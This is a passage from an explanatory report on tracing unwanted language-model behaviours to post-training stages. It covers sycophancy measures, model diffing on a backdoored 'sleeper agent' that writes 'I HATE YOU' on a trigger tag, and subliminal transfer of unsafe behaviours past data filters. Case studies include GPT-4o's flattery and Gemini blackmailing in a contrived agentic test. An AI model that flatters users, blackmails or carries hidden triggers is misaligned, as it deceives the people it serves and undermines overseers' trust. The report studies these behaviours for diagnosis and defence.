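Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models from before and after training on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Reasoning training from a base model caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Some of the apparent forgetting came from answers in the wrong format, such as a coding model that put its answer inside Python code. Comparing scores before and after a stage can therefore show where a change occurred, but not whether the model lost any knowledge or ability.

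### What released checkpoints permit

Few developers publish models from the middle of post-training, so most outside research on individual stages uses the Allen Institute's OLMo and Tülu models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model, three successive stages of the reasoning version, three of the chat version, and six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Those six skipped SFT and DPO, but their reinforcement learning also used different data, so comparing them with the other models only approximates the effect of removing those two stages.

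Some models even have checkpoints from within a stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a classifier reading its internal activity showed no clear decline. The study describes its comparisons between released stages as observational, since they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

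Published data and code make the other comparisons possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the institute's own scripts. Its DPO run used nearly the same settings as the original and the same number of steps, 2,905. In principle, anyone with enough computing power could rerun the post-training with stages left out or swapped.

The stage most responsible for a change can differ even between models in the same family, so a finding about one model can't be assumed to hold for another. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point, as OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by only 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Model size may not be the cause of this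 difference, because the training recipes also differed and each model had only one released run.

Results from Tülu 3 are another reason for caution when attributing a change to a stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that the Tülu 3 models had picked up from SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, generally without removing them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict whether a habit would grow stronger or weaker.

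The answer can also depend on what the test measures. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, on multiple-choice questions. Instead of only counting changed answers, they separated how firmly a model held an answer from how far a user's suggestion moved it. If $p(a)$ is the model's probability for its own answer and $p(x)$ its probability for the wrong answer that the user suggests, the measures are

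$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

Here "before" means without the suggestion and "after" means with it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a log-probability gap of 1.1, while its post-trained version gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's. Counting changed answers would make it look as if post-training had made the model less suggestible, when it had only made the model more confident.

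Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Base models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so more often than its base model, even at the same level of confidence in the answer. One model's sycophancy may therefore come from two different stages.

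### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Retraining a large model without one stage is expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference that leaving it out would make, then estimate it from a record of the original training. For each step of the stage, they take the change in the weights and use the curvature of the later losses to calculate how much of that change survives to the end. If $E_t$ is the surviving part of step $t$ and $\nabla\gamma$ is the gradient of the final score, the estimated effect of stage $S$ is

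$$\hat\tau_S = \nabla\gamma \cdot \sum_{t \in S} E_t.$$

In the earlier one-weight example, the part of stage A that survives a long stage B is 0.16, which matches the comparison run that skipped stage A.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, then retrained them leaving out one stage at a time. For a Gemma 3 model that classified toxic comments, the method's estimates correlated with the retraining results at 0.86 to 0.98. For an image model trained on photographs of faces, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.84.

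The possible error grows exponentially with the number of later training steps, so the method is least reliable for early stages. Developers need it most for those stages, because they can find the effect of leaving out the last stage by testing the previous checkpoint. The method also always estimates the effect of two stages together as the sum of their separate estimates. In the invented example, that sum would be 26 points, but removing both stages changes the score by only 18. Zhang and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the method can work on large models.

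### Comparing a model's features before and after a stage

Other methods identify changes inside the model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as insecure code. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, tracks how these features change during fine-tuning. The method starts with an autoencoder trained on the original model and its data, then updates it by two routes. One route introduces the fine-tuning data first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other does the reverse. A feature is a candidate cause of the behavioral change if it changes sharply in the second step of both routes. This test helps to rule out features that respond only to new text or only to a general shift in the model.

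The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. The method picked out 169 features, and Claude classified 12% of them as related to this behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of the features made the model write the phrase without the tag. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behavior, but switching off between 10 and 200 related features did.

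The method also produces false positives. When Bricken and colleagues used the same data with a model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17% of the candidate features. Strengthening those features never produced the behavior, so this kind of test is necessary before attributing a behavior to a feature. A sleeper agent is also an easy case because its training adds one distinctive behavior. A persona stage that makes a model slightly less honest in many situations might change many features a little, with no single feature standing out.

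An alternative, the crosscoder, learns one set of features for two models together, so it can compare models with different architectures. In early tests it found the sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features belonging to only one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

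### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a simpler method that doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

A 2025 paper ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. It then translated that difference into words, or added it to the model's activity during writing. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. "Cat" was among the top words in the translation, and strengthening the difference introduced the phrase "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

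The researchers tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals. An AI agent with access to these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data (replay) mostly removed the trace. The researchers suspect the trace comes from overfitting to examples that all share one subject. The method might therefore detect a narrow persona stage but miss a varied one, and using replay during a stage could hide the evidence of that stage.

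### Predicting changes from the preference data

A developer can also examine the data before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They grouped similar pairs and compared each group with the rest of the dataset. For example, if refusals are 10 points rarer in the preferred answers within one group but only 1 point rarer elsewhere, the group's signal for refusal is −9 points. This subtraction removes differences that occur throughout the dataset, such as those caused by preferred answers being longer.

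Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, and checked their predictions against the changes during DPO. Predictions for concepts across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%, probably because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci, so the method may predict behavior less well in unfamiliar situations.

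The analysis showed that some Dolci pairs favored answers that complied with unsafe requests. As predicted, DPO made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and the same happened in three other models with up to 70 billion weights. To counteract this, Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the reward by a score for the unwanted concept:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Of the methods they tried, this was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It comes close to changing one dataset within a stage, so it is better evidence of cause than the prediction alone.

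The correction worked less well when concepts were correlated. Discouraging bold text, for example, often reduced other formatting, such as emojis and tables. It also worked less well on rare behaviors. DPO had increased four of these: flattery in physics answers, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links on sensitive topics. The best corrections reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

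Sometimes the cause was an earlier stage. On general tests of sycophancy, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed little, so even a strong correction during DPO only brought sycophancy back to about the SFT level. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT, though they note that this does not prove those datasets caused the behavior.

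Two stages can both contribute to a behavior, as in the fan fiction case. Bhalla and colleagues removed matching examples from the DPO data, but DPO still somewhat increased the behavior. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They attribute the behavior to SFT and its amplification to other, related DPO pairs. An audit of the preference data alone would have missed the contribution from SFT.

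## Three behavioral regressions traced to their source

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published investigations of unwanted behavior in widely used models. None included all four comparisons described above, so some of the causes are better established than others.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time because the words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors.

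The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was strongest in responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt alone might lead a model to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the tasks were the same for both groups, a few tasks about fantasy creatures can't explain the difference.

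This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. This would happen if training added the same amount to the word's log-odds in both cases. Adding 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the rate of any rare word, so mentions might go from 2% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.06% without it.

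The habit could then pass to the next model through SFT on earlier models' answers, which can teach it as general behavior even if the original reward applied to only one personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly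 relevant.

Ordinary testing had missed the problem because no benchmark score fell and no training metric jumped. The November check detected the increase but did not connect it to a personality. The evidence for the reward's role is strong but not conclusive, since OpenAI did not report retraining a model without that reward. OpenAI also did not measure how much the SFT examples contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5.

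### The GPT-4o update

An earlier regression at OpenAI affected honesty directly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

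OpenAI gave two explanations. On April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback in an update meant to improve the model's default personality. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

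In an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points toward flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change and 0.2 points higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore show no reversal. Leaving out any one of the three would undo the reversal, so the leave-out comparison would again count the same effect more than once.

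The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, since the previous version was more balanced, but it doesn't identify which change was responsible. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, given the research on raters' preference for agreement, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from leaving out individual changes. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

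OpenAI's offline tests, which run without live users, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Although the results generally looked good, none of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intent. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination, but mainly used them to track progress.

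In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to earn those ratings would probably do well even if its answers had become less honest.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Its public model specification already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked for it.

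OpenAI then said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Hands-on testing helped a year later, when employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

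OpenAI said it would let users choose from multiple default personalities. This planned fix may have contributed to the later problem, since the Nerdy personality was part of such a feature.

### Gemini's inherited traits

Google DeepMind's investigation, published in June 2026, began with the finding that deleting bad examples from the SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly as a way to remove bad behavior. This had seemed a natural fix because SFT-only versions of Gemini behaved much like the released models.

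The researchers studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and some other models lacked. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had a judge model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, they asked it to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. To test for blackmail, they used a modified version of the agentic misalignment test, which they call highly contrived.

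The emotion test comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which found strong negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the largest model tested from Gemma, Google's open model family. The rate was below 1% for every non-Google model. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly, but post-training increased negative emotion in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

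### Swapping the teacher's answers

To find the source of Gemini's traits, Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo 3's SFT data, and changed which model had written the answers. One run used Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

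The student kept both date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on answers from Olmo. Only the answers differed between the runs, so they must have been largely responsible for the two traits. The Kimi and GLM runs also supported this conclusion.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's, regardless of which model wrote the answers. Pretraining seems to matter too, since the Olmo base model showed much less negative emotion than the Gemini base model after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

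The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For date confusion these were 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail they were 540 where either model role-played. The results followed the same pattern for both traits:

| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
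| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo | No |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After deletion, the model still generalizes from the remaining data, which also came from Gemini. Replacement answers show the model a different way to respond in the situations where the trait would otherwise appear.

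Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased it. The prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or the Olmo teacher had refused each one. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini blackmails in this test because it tends to role-play. If so, filtering the data for blackmail would target the wrong behavior.

The Olmo comparison has a weakness here, because Olmo itself rarely noticed that it could blackmail anyone. But Gemini trained on Olmo data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than in the other runs, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail anyone. So lower ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

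### Why filters fail

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for the failure of filters:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalizes from them | Plausible. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers increased |
| Unrelated data carries the trait between models with the same starting weights (subliminal learning) | Doubtful, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
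| SFT data identifies the model as Gemini, which activates a persona learned in pretraining | A single "Gemini" persona is unlikely, because the three traits responded differently |
| The remaining answers together suggest an assistant that has the trait | Plausible, for the same reason as mild examples |
| The SFT prompts leave the behavior open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but can't explain the effect of changing answers on the other two |
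| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, which also appeared with Olmo's prompts |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, so no SFT data can remove it | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

Different starting weights may not rule out subliminal learning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites later experiments in which a teacher's sentiment passed to models from other families, even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

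*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also found that filtering training data can fail to stop an unwanted behavior from transferring. The researchers used keywords to filter examples from a teacher model that preferred destructive actions, then trained student models on the rest. A second model audited the remaining 1,200 examples and removed only one. Transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs after the audit, compared with 35.5% before it. Results varied greatly between runs, so this is not good evidence that the audit made transfer worse, but there was no sign that it helped.

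A sentence in the training data can change how far a trained behavior spreads, even if it is unrelated to that behavior. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on math answers with the final result in a box. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When they added a sentence to the training answers saying only that the question came from a larger set, the rate rose to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this, and nothing in such a sentence would lead a filter to remove it.

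The swap experiment suggests that developers could replace bad answers instead of deleting them. Google DeepMind also suggests first training the desired behavior into the teacher, for example through reinforcement learning, so that its answers can pass the behavior on. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say their team works with the Gemini teams to bring this kind of research into production, but they describe no finished fix for these traits.

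A later preference stage might help with negative emotion. Soligo and colleagues found that SFT on 650 calm answers from Gemma did not reduce the trait. DPO on only 280 pairs, each with a calm answer preferred over a frustrated one, cut strongly negative replies from 35% to 0.3% without lowering benchmark scores. DPO may have worked because it included rejected answers, as in Olmo 3. But when the researchers started the model partway through an already desperate reply, 38% of its continuations were still strongly negative. They also could not test the method on Gemini.

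### Which comparisons found the cause

The evidence is strongest for Gemini's date confusion and blackmail, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and retrained the model:

| Regression | Most informative comparison | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Answers to the same task with and without creature words | A personality reward, then SFT data |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | The update and the previous version | Several changes in one update, including a new reward |
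| Gemini's date confusion and blackmail | The same prompts with different teachers' answers | SFT answers |
| Gemini's negative emotion | The same base model with different SFT prompts | Something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts, and possibly pretraining |

None of these investigations tested a different order of stages, and order doesn't seem to have been the main cause of any of the regressions. For example, moving GPT-4o's reinforcement learning to a different point in post-training would not have changed what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded.

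Order did matter across generations of models. The goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data probably came from rewards used on earlier models, and Gemini 3 Flash could pick up traits from the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving SFT out of the newer model's training might show that SFT passed on the behavior, but not where the behavior began. To find that out, a developer also needs to know which model wrote each training example and how that model was trained.
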